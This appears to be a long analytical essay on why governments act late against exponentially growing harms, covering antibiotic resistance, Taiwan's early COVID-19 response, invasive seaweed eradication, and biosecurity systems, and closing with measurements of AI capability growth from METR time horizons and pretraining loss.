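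NDM cases may not keep rising this quickly. epocrates' *CDC warns of surge in deadly drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) reports 1.35 cases per 100,000 people in 2023, up from 0.25 in 2019. Cases are still rare, and four years of growth is not enough to predict where the rate will level off. More testing could explain part of the rise, but hospitals also miss cases. CDC (2025), the American public health agency, said that many laboratories cannot test for NDM and that doctors may not suspect it because it used to be uncommon. Missed cases delay effective treatment and give the bacteria more time to spread.

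### Whether slow change escapes notice

David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, an American research institute, has suggested that the public and politicians tend to overlook anything that changes by less than about 2% to 3% a year. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) reports this idea and counts antimicrobial resistance among the "Slow Problems" that governments neglect. Deaths are forecast to grow by 1.8% a year, just below that threshold. In the example with 990 constant infections, the total also grows by less than 3% a year for the first five years, while the new type multiplies more than eightfold.

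The evidence for a threshold is weak. Olson says that deforestation and US population growth, both around 1% a year, attract little attention, while college tuition and health care costs, rising by more than 6%, make headlines. None of these examples lies between 1% and 6%, so they cannot place a threshold at 2% or 3%. Families also pay tuition and medical bills themselves, which would draw attention at any growth rate. A proper test would compare news coverage of many trends that differ in speed but affect people in similar ways.

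The growth in resistant bloodstream infections in England could be above or below Rejeski's threshold, depending on which years a journalist compares. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports 18,086 cases in 2019 and 21,129 in 2025, an average rise of 2.6% a year. But cases rose by 9.3% in 2024 and 3.2% in 2025.

Antibiotic resistance has also had plenty of official attention, regardless of how fast it has grown. The UN General Assembly has taken it up twice.

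### What ignorance can and cannot explain

Exponential growth bias would hardly affect a forecast of total deaths from resistance. Someone who extended the first year's increase from 2021 in a straight line would expect 1.73 million attributable deaths in 2050, 9% below the exponential forecast of 1.91 million. For NDM, the same mistake matters within a few years. A straight line from 2019 at the average annual growth rate would predict a threefold rise by 2023, but the actual rise was 5.6-fold.

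So the bias, along with poor testing, may have slowed the response to particular resistant bacteria. But the bias cannot explain why Europe took 37 years to stop farmers using antibiotics as growth promoters, or why governments signed declarations and then underfunded most national plans. Their scientific advisers had explained how resistance arises, and governments generally accepted the explanation.

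The case for addressing larger present harms first is stronger for antibiotic resistance than it was for COVID-19. In 2021, resistance caused about one in twelve deaths from infections other than COVID-19, so a poor country might sensibly spend its money on clean water, vaccines and basic hospital care. Those measures also reduce resistance, because people who don't catch an infection don't need antibiotics for it. They probably account for much of the 60% fall in deaths attributable to resistance among young children.

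*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimates that better care for infections, including wider access to antibiotics, would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while a steady supply of new drugs against the bacteria that carry much of the most dangerous resistance would prevent 11.1 million. The first figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance, so better care is not necessarily eight times as effective against resistance itself. But the estimates do suggest that a government can act on the steady harm and the growing one at once, which makes failing to fund either harder to defend.

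### Who pays for each dose

Antibiotics work less well the more people use them, so everyone who takes one uses up a little of a shared resource. The patient gets the benefit of the dose, while the harm from resistance falls on everybody. Suppose a course of antibiotics is worth b to a patient and does total harm D through resistance, spread evenly over N people. The course is worth taking for society only if

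b > D

but it is worth taking for the patient if

b > D/N

A course of antibiotics that clears up a cough slightly sooner might be worth £5 to the patient and do £20 of harm by adding to resistance. If that harm is spread over 60 million people, the patient's share is far less than a penny. Explaining resistance to the patient changes almost nothing, because the patient would still gain by taking the drug. A doctor with a worried patient and an uncertain diagnosis is in much the same position, since refusing could harm this patient while prescribing will mostly harm strangers.

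A government that restricts antibiotics faces political opposition at home, but resistant bacteria can still arrive from abroad. Bacteria with the NDM resistance gene first appeared in the United States mainly among people who had received medical care overseas, according to CBS News' *Cases of drug-resistant "nightmare bacteria" are rising in the U.S*. Fletcher cites an August 2026 study that found persistent overuse of antibiotics in 72% of the countries and territories with data.

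In England, NHS antibiotic use fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, but resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%. The rise might have been larger without the cuts, and an ageing population accounts for some of it, since nearly half the cases were in people over 74. Still, cutting use in one country seems to provide only limited protection, which gives each country less reason to act before others do.

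In many poor countries, children die because they can't get antibiotics, so antibiotic use needs to rise in some places and fall in others. A simple tax or quota on antibiotics could reduce resistance but still lead to deaths.

### Farm interests

A farmer who gives antibiotics to healthy animals gains from each dose, while everyone shares the harm. Farmers and drug manufacturers are organised and can lobby, but the people who will catch resistant infections in ten years can't, because they don't yet know who they are.

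In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to stop farmers using penicillin and tetracyclines to promote growth. Members of Congress told the agency to wait for more research. It formally withdrew the proposal in 2011 and instead asked manufacturers to change their labels voluntarily. Farmers could use medically important antibiotics for growth promotion until 2017.

Some of the doubt was genuine. Researchers could show that resistant bacteria passed from animals to people, but found it much harder to estimate how many human infections began on farms. A legislator who asked for better evidence was not necessarily trying to help farmers. But while the research continued, farmers kept benefiting from antibiotics and patients bore the risk, so the people best able to end the delay had little reason to.

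Governments can act despite farm interests. Britain has made more progress with animals than with people, and Denmark and the Netherlands cut antibiotic use on farms with much tighter controls. A few thousand vets and large farms may be easier to supervise than millions of patients.

### Why a reserve antibiotic earns little

New antibiotics can replace those that fail, but companies have little reason to develop them. Doctors should keep a drug that works against highly resistant bacteria in reserve, because heavy use would soon make it useless too. A company paid by the dose therefore earns least from the antibiotics that most need protecting. If a drug cost £500 million to develop and hospitals gave it to 1,000 patients a year at £5,000 each, sales would take 100 years to cover the development cost. The American company Achaogen won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and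 filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model guidance on commercial arrangements* describes this as a market failure and offers to pay companies a fixed annual fee for a drug, however much of it doctors use. The fee is based mainly on the drug's value to patients and the NHS, so the company gains nothing from pushing sales. According to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*, the pilot paid £10 million a year for each of two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, with the possibility of doubling the fee for especially good value.

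NHS England calls the pilot a success. The pilot showed that a health service can value an antibiotic and pay for it regardless of how many doses are used. But it could not show that subscriptions lead companies to invent new antibiotics, because both drugs in the pilot already existed.

Expansion of the subscription model for new antibiotics has been slow. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024) describes a budget of £100 million a year for contracts worth £5 million to £20 million each. NHS England's tender set a start date of 1 April 2026. In June 2026, two months after that date, NHS England published an agreement for NICE, which assesses the value of medicines, to help evaluate the products (*Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme*). Marshall reports that the contracts will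 now start in 2027, eight years after the government announced the model.

Even the top fee would take 25 years to repay the £500 million in the example, so British subscriptions can support a new drug only if other countries pay as well. The initial contracts also last at most three years, but a company starting work on a new antibiotic today needs to know what governments will pay more than a decade from now.

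Other countries have begun to act. In the United States, the bipartisan Stop Superbugs Act would let the National Institutes of Health support clinical trials, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. This would make antibiotics cheaper to develop but would not increase what they earn. The European Union adopted two incentives on 25 November 2026, according to DZIF's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). The first is a voucher that a company receives for developing a priority antibiotic and can use to delay competition for another of its medicines. The voucher provides a large reward without a new budget, but health services pay for it through higher prices for the other medicine.

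The second is a subscription scheme that member states can choose to join, so it recreates the shared-resource problem among governments. If enough countries pay to keep a new antibiotic on the market, a country that stayed out may still be able to buy it when its patients need it.

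## Which institutional designs have produced earlier action

Some authorities have acted against a growing harm while it was still small. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan three weeks before it confirmed its first case of COVID-19, and California agencies started killing an invasive seaweed 17 days after a diver noticed it. These authorities may have had laws, money or habits that others could copy. They may also have been lucky, or still frightened by an earlier disaster.

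### Taiwan's first three weeks

At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, someone posted a screenshot on PTT, Taiwan's biggest online bulletin board, of messages in which the Chinese doctor Li Wenliang mentioned "seven cases of SARS" from a seafood market in Wuhan. An hour later, a doctor at Taiwan's disease control agency shared the post in a private chat group, where Philip Lo, then the agency's spokesman, saw it (Taipei Times, 2020). The post included a test report, which Lo could have dismissed because it had no date or official stamp, but he guessed that a doctor had passed it on as soon as the results came back.

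Taiwan emailed the WHO the same day. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) describes the email as a warning that the disease might spread between people, though the WHO denied receiving any such warning. Officials also started boarding direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever or signs of pneumonia. On the first 26 flights they inspected 2,845 people and found 13 with symptoms, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. They soon stopped monitoring seven of them, and the other six were improving or had recovered. The checks were cheap and easy to stop, so Taiwan would have lost little if the warning had been false.

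The table gives the next steps, as described in *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) and *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020).

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| First week of January | The agency asks doctors to report patients with fever and respiratory symptoms who have been to Wuhan |
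| 12 January | Its laboratory has a test that takes four hours instead of 24 |
| 15 January | Doctors must report suspected cases within 24 hours, and the government may quarantine people |
| 20 January | The Central Epidemic Command Center opens |
| 21 January | Taiwan confirms its first case, a woman with symptoms whom airport staff had sent straight to hospital |
| 23 January | Taiwan bans visitors from Wuhan |
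| 24 January | Taiwan bans the export of surgical masks |
| 27 January | Doctors can see patients' recent travel in their health insurance records |

The command centre, which could coordinate several ministries, was running a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. If infections double every three days, an outbreak can grow a hundredfold in the 20 days between the online post and the centre's opening.

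Taiwan could move this fast partly because of changes it made after SARS, which killed 73 people there in 2003 (37 according to Lin and Braund's team). Wang (2020), in *How Can a Democracy Effectively Respond to COVID-19*, writes that 94% of the known infections happened inside hospitals. The authorities sealed one Taipei hospital with 930 staff and 240 patients inside.

*Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* dates the main law, the Communicable Disease Control Act, to 1999, before SARS. The legislature amended it after the SARS outbreak, in which central and local governments had clashed over who was in charge. According to Lin, Wu and Wu (2020), in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, the act gives the health ministry, and particularly its disease control agency, the exclusive power to declare a public health emergency.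 Compulsory reporting and quarantine follow once the ministry places a disease in the act's fifth category. On 15 January officials only had to classify the virus, because legislators had debated the powers years before.

Taiwan also had supplies. On 20 January the government held 44 million surgical masks, about two for each resident, and had 1,100 isolation rooms that kept contaminated air from escaping. The masks would not last long, so the government took over domestic production, rationed masks through health insurance cards and paid for new machines. By early March, daily output had risen from 2.4 million masks to 13 million.

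Jason Wang, the Stanford researcher behind both accounts, counted at least 124 actions by Taiwan in about five weeks, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command*. The total is a poor measure of effort because the published list includes actions as different as a ban on Chinese visitors and a plan to punish people who sold masks from claw machines.

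One of the most useful actions was a search for cases that doctors had missed. On 12 February the agency decided to test for the new virus in people with severe flu-like illness who had tested negative for influenza. It used the insurance records to find 113 such patients, and one tested positive. He died that evening. Officials traced his contacts and found three infected relatives, one without symptoms.

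Taiwan's response had lapses. Passengers from the *Diamond Princess*, the cruise ship that later had hundreds of cases, went sightseeing there on 31 January. Lin, Wu and Wu argue that the government had no legal basis for publishing the names of quarantined people who had travelled "unnecessarily", and that people could not appeal against several uses of their data. But by mid-September 2020 Taiwan had recorded only 499 cases and seven deaths, with schools open and no lockdown.

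### One seaweed in two seas

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed that people keep in aquariums. A cold-tolerant strain reached the Mediterranean in 1984, apparently from Monaco's oceanographic museum. It spreads when an anchor or a current carries off a fragment, and it smothers native plants.

In August 1989 the biologist Alexandre Meinesz found a hectare of the weed below the museum. Scientists at the time expected its area to multiply by six each year, enough to turn one square metre into a hectare in just over five years. Farrar (2000), in *Green menance in a sea of red tape*, describes the response, mostly from Meinesz's side. France and Monaco each denied that the weed was in its waters. In spring 1990 Meinesz found more of it a kilometre away, on the French coast, but his report led to no action. In 1991 a government official in Paris told him that her ministry had many other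 problems.

Later that year Meinesz's team worked out that the weed was spreading only by fragments, so a ban on anchoring along two kilometres of coast might have contained it. The authorities set up four committees instead of imposing one. A senior scientist in Monaco accused Meinesz of stirring up trouble to get money for his laboratory. By 2000 the weed was growing at 120 sites between Spain and Croatia.

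On 12 June 2000, the leader of a dive team mapping eelgrass for a power company noticed a plant that didn't belong in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, near San Diego. Specialists identified it as the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* within three days (Anderson, *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*). Agencies, landowners and local groups formed the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team and agreed to eradicate it. On 29 June, divers began covering the seaweed with plastic sheets and pumping chlorine underneath. In tests of several chemicals, only household bleach had visibly damaged the plant after a few hours.

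California had no standing team or emergency fund for such a plant. But it had a warning from the Mediterranean, and the United States had listed the weed as noxious in 1999, so nobody had to debate whether it was dangerous. An official at the regional water board then suggested handling the invasion as an oil spill, which released $100,000 of clean-up money almost immediately and sped up the permits. The divers who had found the weed were already working in the lagoon and could start treating it.

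Scientists disagreed about whether California's plan to eradicate the weed Caulerpa would work. Some wanted to study how it grew in California before anyone killed it. On a review panel of 11 experts, six thought the chance of eradication was below 50%, and five put it at around 80%. California went ahead with the plan, and in July 2006 it announced that the weed was gone. According to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Report Sightings of Caulerpa*, the effort took six years and cost more than $7 million.

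At sixfold growth a year, the weed would have expanded by only about 9% in those 17 days. Starting after two months would probably have worked nearly as well, provided the weed did not escape to the open sea. Taiwan did not have that much time because it was facing a virus.

Most of the six years went on making sure. To measure how well they searched, the divers looked for plastic copies of the weed that somebody else had hidden, and found 30% to 80% of them on each pass, depending mainly on how clear the water was. If each pass independently finds a share f of the plants, the chance that a plant survives n passes unnoticed is

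(1 − f)^n

After five passes, this is 17% in murky water (f = 0.3) but 0.03% in clear water (f = 0.8). Anyone who stopped paying for dives after the first empty search would have risked losing the whole investment.

The weed's later history in the Mediterranean makes the comparison less favorable to California. In *A tale of two invaders*, Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues (2015) tracked it along the coast of Liguria, Italy. It covered about 8,600 hectares at its peak in the late 1990s, then collapsed without human intervention to no more than 150 hectares by 2009–2013. Before that, it had also spread much more slowly there than the forecast of sixfold growth. A related seaweed that had caused less concern reached 12,500 hectares and was still expanding.

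Nobody knows why the collapse happened. In *Caulerpa taxifolia var. distichophylla*, Meinesz and Meinesz (2026) describe the same fast expansion and abrupt decline in a bay near Nice, where they have now found a new variety. The Californian weed might also have collapsed on its own, in which case the $7 million achieved less than it seemed to. But nobody could have predicted that in 2000, and ten years of damage to eelgrass would have been a lot to accept just to find out.

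### Resistant bacteria in Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1994, Danish farmers fed their animals about 24,000 kilograms of the growth promoter avoparcin, while Danish doctors used about 24 kilograms of the related hospital drug vancomycin. After researchers found bacteria resistant to both drugs in Danish chickens and pigs, the government banned avoparcin in May 1995 without waiting for patients to fall ill. It used a European rule that let a country suspend a feed additive it considered dangerous. The European Commission's scientific advisers thought Denmark had not proved its case, but the Commission extended the ban to the whole European Union two years later.

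In 1995 Denmark also founded DANMAP, a programme that tracks antibiotic use and resistance in animals, food and people. Officials could use its data to check whether the ban worked. In chickens, the resistant share of one common gut bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium*, fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed near 20% for several years, because the resistance gene was on the same plasmid as a gene for resistance to tylosin, another growth promoter that farmers were still using. The resistant share in pigs fell after they stopped using tylosin.

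The benefit to patients is harder to establish. Few Danes had vancomycin-resistant infections in 1995, so there was little to reduce. American hospitals had a serious problem with these infections even though American farmers never used avoparcin, which suggests that heavy hospital use of vancomycin was another cause. The ban also had side effects. After Danish farmers gave up the remaining growth promoters, more piglets had diarrhoea and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat them.

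Denmark did not repeat its early success when a strain of MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*) spread in pigs. The share of pig herds carrying it rose from about 16% around 2011 to 68% in 2014 and 88% in 2016. Danish surveillance recorded the rise, but no rule required anyone to stop it. Norway began clearing the strain from infected herds in 2013, while it was still rare, and has largely kept it out.

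Dutch hospitals have had such a rule for MRSA in people since the late 1980s. Under a policy known as "search and destroy", hospitals isolate high-risk patients on arrival, such as people who have recently been in a foreign hospital, until they test negative. If a patient unexpectedly turns out to carry MRSA, the hospital tests the patient's wardmates and the staff who gave care. Staff who carry it stay away from patients until treatment has cleared it.

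In the early 2000s, MRSA made up about 1% of *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections in the Netherlands and more than 40% in the United Kingdom. Dutch doctors also prescribe fewer antibiotics than most, so the policy of isolating carriers isn't the only reason for the difference. The policy is much easier to run while carriers are rare. A hospital that admits 20,000 patients a year has to isolate 20 of them if one in 1,000 carries MRSA, and 1,000 if one in 20 does. A country that adopts the policy late may not have enough single rooms.

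The Dutch rule also missed a group of carriers. Hospitals tested people with links to foreign hospitals for MRSA, but around 2004 doctors discovered that many Dutch pig farmers carried the pig strain. The guidelines were then extended to include testing people who work with pigs.

### New Zealand's traps and agreements

New Zealand depends on farm exports and has many species that live nowhere else, so it guards its borders closely against pests. Its Biosecurity Act of 1993 lets officials search goods, restrict the movement of plants and animals, and destroy infested property. Officials can do this as soon as they suspect a pest, without asking parliament for new powers.

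New Zealand's fruit fly surveillance is a good example of a system designed for early action. The country keeps more than 7,000 baited traps near ports, airports and towns, and a single male fly in a trap is enough to start a response. Officials stop people moving fruit out of the surrounding area, set more traps and search gardens for larvae. In February 2015, a trap in Auckland caught a Queensland fruit fly. Searchers found a small breeding population, and the government declared it eradicated that December, at a cost of around NZ$15 million.

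Since 2014, New Zealand's government has signed standing agreements with farming industries on responding to pests. An industry that joins helps decide how to respond to pests that threaten it and pays part of the cost, which it can cap in advance. Kiwifruit growers, whose vines a bacterial disease had devastated from 2010, were among the first to join. With an agreement in place, the government and the industry don't have to negotiate who pays while a pest spreads.

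The system failed with *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, arthritis and udder infections in cattle. A dairy farm reported sick cows in July 2017, but investigators later concluded that the disease had probably arrived more than a year earlier. Many farmers had not recorded every movement of cattle in a national database, as they were supposed to, so officials couldn't tell which herds had received infected animals.

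The government and the farming bodies also had to agree on how to split the costs while the outbreak was under way. In May 2018 they announced that they would try to eradicate the disease over ten years, at an expected cost of NZ$886 million, with farmers paying 32%. New Zealand had the powers and the people to act on a known infection, but it had no system in place to detect this one.

### Testing five features

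The early responses suggest five features that an institution might copy. None of them was present everywhere.

| Feature | Clearest example | Early response without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority granted beforehand | Taiwan's disease law | California, which borrowed powers meant for oil spills |
| A trigger that does not wait for counted deaths | One fruit fly in New Zealand | Taiwan, where officials used their judgement |
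| Surveillance that looks for rare cases | Dutch tests on arrival at hospital | California, where eelgrass divers found the weed by chance |
| Reserved money | New Zealand's cost-sharing agreements | California, which had no fund for invasive species |
| Protection for people who raise false alarms | New Zealand's compensation for farmers | Taiwan, which fined people for false rumours |

Prior authority saved time in Taiwan. Lack of it delayed action by years in the Mediterranean, where two governments could each say the weed was the other's problem. In California, no single agency had both the authority and the money to do the work. Anderson suspects this may have helped, because it forced people to cooperate. The water board's general power to order a clean-up proved more useful than an unfunded plan for this one species would have been.

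Legal power alone does not ensure early action. British ministers closed pubs and shops in March 2020 under a 1984 public health law, so they had held the power throughout the weeks of delay.

Triggers work best against a threat that the institution already knows. An official who finds a Queensland fruit fly doesn't need to weigh the evidence again, and can't postpone an unpopular decision by asking for more evidence. But nobody could have written a rule in 2018 that named the new coronavirus. Taiwan acted early because officials took an unconfirmed report seriously, and Lin, Wu and Wu stress that politics and distrust of China, as well as science, influenced the early steps.

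Once it knew more, Taiwan added triggers for suspending classes and closing schools. From 21 February, one case in a class of younger pupils suspended that class for 14 days, two cases in a school closed the school, and closures at a third of a district's schools closed the rest. Wang and colleagues list these rules among the government's actions. None of the triggers required a death, and a false alarm would have meant one class missing two weeks of lessons.

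Taiwan's search for missed infections is good evidence for surveillance of rare cases, although only one of the 113 patients had the virus. An official who judged the search by its hit rate would have called it off. But if no one is obliged to act on the findings, surveillance can end up only documenting the failure. Meinesz published reports for years charting the weed's spread, and Danish officials watched the pig strain of MRSA reach most herds.

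Reserved money matters most in the first weeks, when the sums needed are small. The $100,000 from the oil-spill fund was less than 2% of what California eventually spent. Anderson recommends giving several agencies at least $500,000 each for rapid responses and running a "pest alarm" drill for each likely invader, at about $5,000 per drill. He compares plans without money and staff to a design for a fire department with no fire station. A reserve also lets agencies pay for a response to a new harm that last year's budget did not include.

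Agreement among the people affected may matter as much as money. In 1997, California's wildlife agency poisoned Lake Davis to remove northern pike, an invasive fish, despite furious local objections. It paid more than $9 million in settlements, and the pike came back. At the lagoon, the action team held public workshops and negotiated with the jet-ski operator whose customers might have spread the weed. The team also kept its network, and the agencies revived it when a related seaweed appeared in Newport Bay in 2021 and San Diego Bay in 2023. In San Diego, they began treatment within about a month. By then, regulators had adopted common standards for surveys and for deciding when a site is clear (Dawson 2024).

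Protection for people who raise false alarms is the least tested of the five. New Zealand compensates farmers for losses caused by its biosecurity measures, so a farmer who reports a sick animal has less to fear, though farmers hit by *Mycoplasma bovis* complained that payment was slow. Meinesz suffered for his warning even though it was accurate, which suggests that scientists with weaker evidence would hesitate to speak up. In January 2020, Taiwan threatened fines of up to NT$3 million (about US$100,000) for spreading false news about the epidemic. Such fines might discourage unverified posts like the anonymous one that Taiwan's own response had begun with. None of these cases shows how much earlier warnings would come if the people who gave them were safe from blame.

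### Trauma, islands and chosen successes

Taiwan's memory of SARS may explain its early action as much as its laws do. People already wore masks when they were ill, officials recognised the word "SARS" as a warning, and voters were willing to accept quarantine. The kiwifruit growers also signed up after a disaster. If fear produces both the new institutions and the quick response, a country that copies the institutions without the fear may not respond as quickly.

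Neither a recent deadly outbreak nor a new public health agency guarantees early action. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and the government founded a national public health agency in 2004, but in 2020 Canada acted much later than Taiwan and had far more deaths.

Taiwan also had unusual reasons to distrust China and the WHO. China had concealed information about SARS, and the WHO has long excluded Taiwan. Chunhuei Chi, a health policy researcher quoted in Fortune, suggests that this exclusion may have helped, because Taiwan put less weight on China's early statement that the virus did not spread between people. China had also restricted travel to Taiwan in 2019, so fewer infected visitors may have arrived in January 2020. But about 850,000 Taiwanese citizens lived in China, and one early model predicted that Taiwan would import more cases than almost anywhere else.

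Geography made some of these risks easier to control, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The Californian weed was in a lagoon, which is easier to clear than an open coast, and it covered about a tenth of a hectare when divers found it, compared with a hectare in Monaco. An island can close its borders more easily than a country with many roads out, but being an island did not ensure early action in Britain. Vietnam shares a long land border with China and recorded no COVID-19 deaths until the end of July 2020. Denmark and the Netherlands also have land borders, and they kept some kinds of resistance low for years.

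A harder problem is that people study these cases because they went well. Agencies that no one has studied may have had clear powers, reserve funds and good surveillance and still waited. A fair test would score institutions before a crisis and then see how early they acted.

### The countries that looked best prepared

The Global Health Security Index came close to such a test by accident. In October 2019 it scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both had many more deaths per person in the first year of COVID-19 than New Zealand, which ranked 35th. (The index did not rank Taiwan.)

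Raw death rates are an unfair test of the index because rich countries tend to have higher scores, older populations and more complete death counts. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) estimated excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had generally done better. The capacities that the index measures, such as laboratory networks, therefore probably helped, but the index could not measure well whether leaders would use them in time.

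Taiwan's later record shows that an institution can act early in one phase and late in the next. *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) compared Taiwan with its neighbours up to the end of 2022.

| Country | Recorded COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 65.8 |
| South Korea | 61.5 |
| Japan | 45.0 |

Almost all of Taiwan's COVID-19 deaths came after the early response that made it famous. It was slow to buy vaccines, and most of the general public did not get a first dose until after the summer of 2021. It relaxed its rules in spring 2022, during the Omicron wave, without a clear plan for the transition, and the sudden rise in cases overwhelmed the health system. Many of those who died were elderly.

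Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the early measures delayed the epidemic instead of preventing it. The delay was still very valuable, because most people who caught the virus in 2022 had been vaccinated, and Taiwan's death rate remained several times lower than Britain's. But the command centre was built to keep a virus out. Buying vaccines before the epidemic arrived and planning how to let the virus in were different tasks, and the government was under little pressure to hurry with either during two years with few cases.

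### An international alarm with one level

In January 2020 the WHO had only one formal alarm, the public health emergency of international concern, which its director-general could either declare or not. When its expert committee was worried but unsure on 22 and 23 January, it had no lower level to recommend. The choice resembles the "go or no-go" decision that Fineberg criticised in the American vaccination campaign of 1976. A graded alarm would have let the WHO ask for inexpensive steps a week earlier, such as checks on travellers and counts of protective equipment, without claiming that the evidence justified more.

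Governments have since amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which the WHO declares international emergencies. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them and then left the WHO in January 2026. They add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. Negotiators had also discussed an earlier, lower alert for events that did not yet amount to an emergency, but left it out of the final text. The reform therefore gives the WHO no new way to issue a lower-level alert while the harm is still small.

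The WHO's members also adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. It commits countries to stronger surveillance and fairer sharing of vaccines, but gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. The members left the exchange of virus samples for vaccines to a separate annex, which they had to adopt before any country could sign the agreement. Sixty countries must then ratify it, and it was still not in force in late 2026. Early detection depends heavily on that exchange. A country that reports a new virus risks travel bans, like the one Taiwan imposed on Wuhan residents on 23 January 2020. It gains little by reporting early unless it is promised vaccines or other help.

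## Whether AI risks grow in the same way, and whether people underestimate them

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. It compared commentary on AI with the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the case counts pointed to one. Schrittwieser thought people were repeating the mistake when they saw AI models make errors and concluded that the models would never do skilled work, although the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months. He predicted that by mid-2026 models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day.

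That forecast did well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. But task length measures only what a model can do, whereas the quantity that kept doubling in early 2020 was the harm itself, so someone could be right about the growth of AI ability and still misjudge the growth of the danger.

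### How METR measures task length

Schrittwieser's figures came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

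p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, h is the model's horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x) turns any number into a probability.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. These task lengths are the time people need, and models usually finish several times faster.

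In January, METR (2026) noted that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold.

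The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months.

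The measure is least reliable for long tasks, because few people have completed them under test conditions. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a large one. This unevenness may account for some of the early exponential growth, but it can't explain growth since 2025, when the leading horizons were already above an hour.

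### The fall in pretraining loss

A second measure doesn't depend on human task times. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its loss over n tokens is

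L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI reports this loss under the name log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in eight months than it did in four years at the old rate.

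The break may have causes other than AI speeding up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the spring 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep rise reflects a backlog of research and should flatten again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

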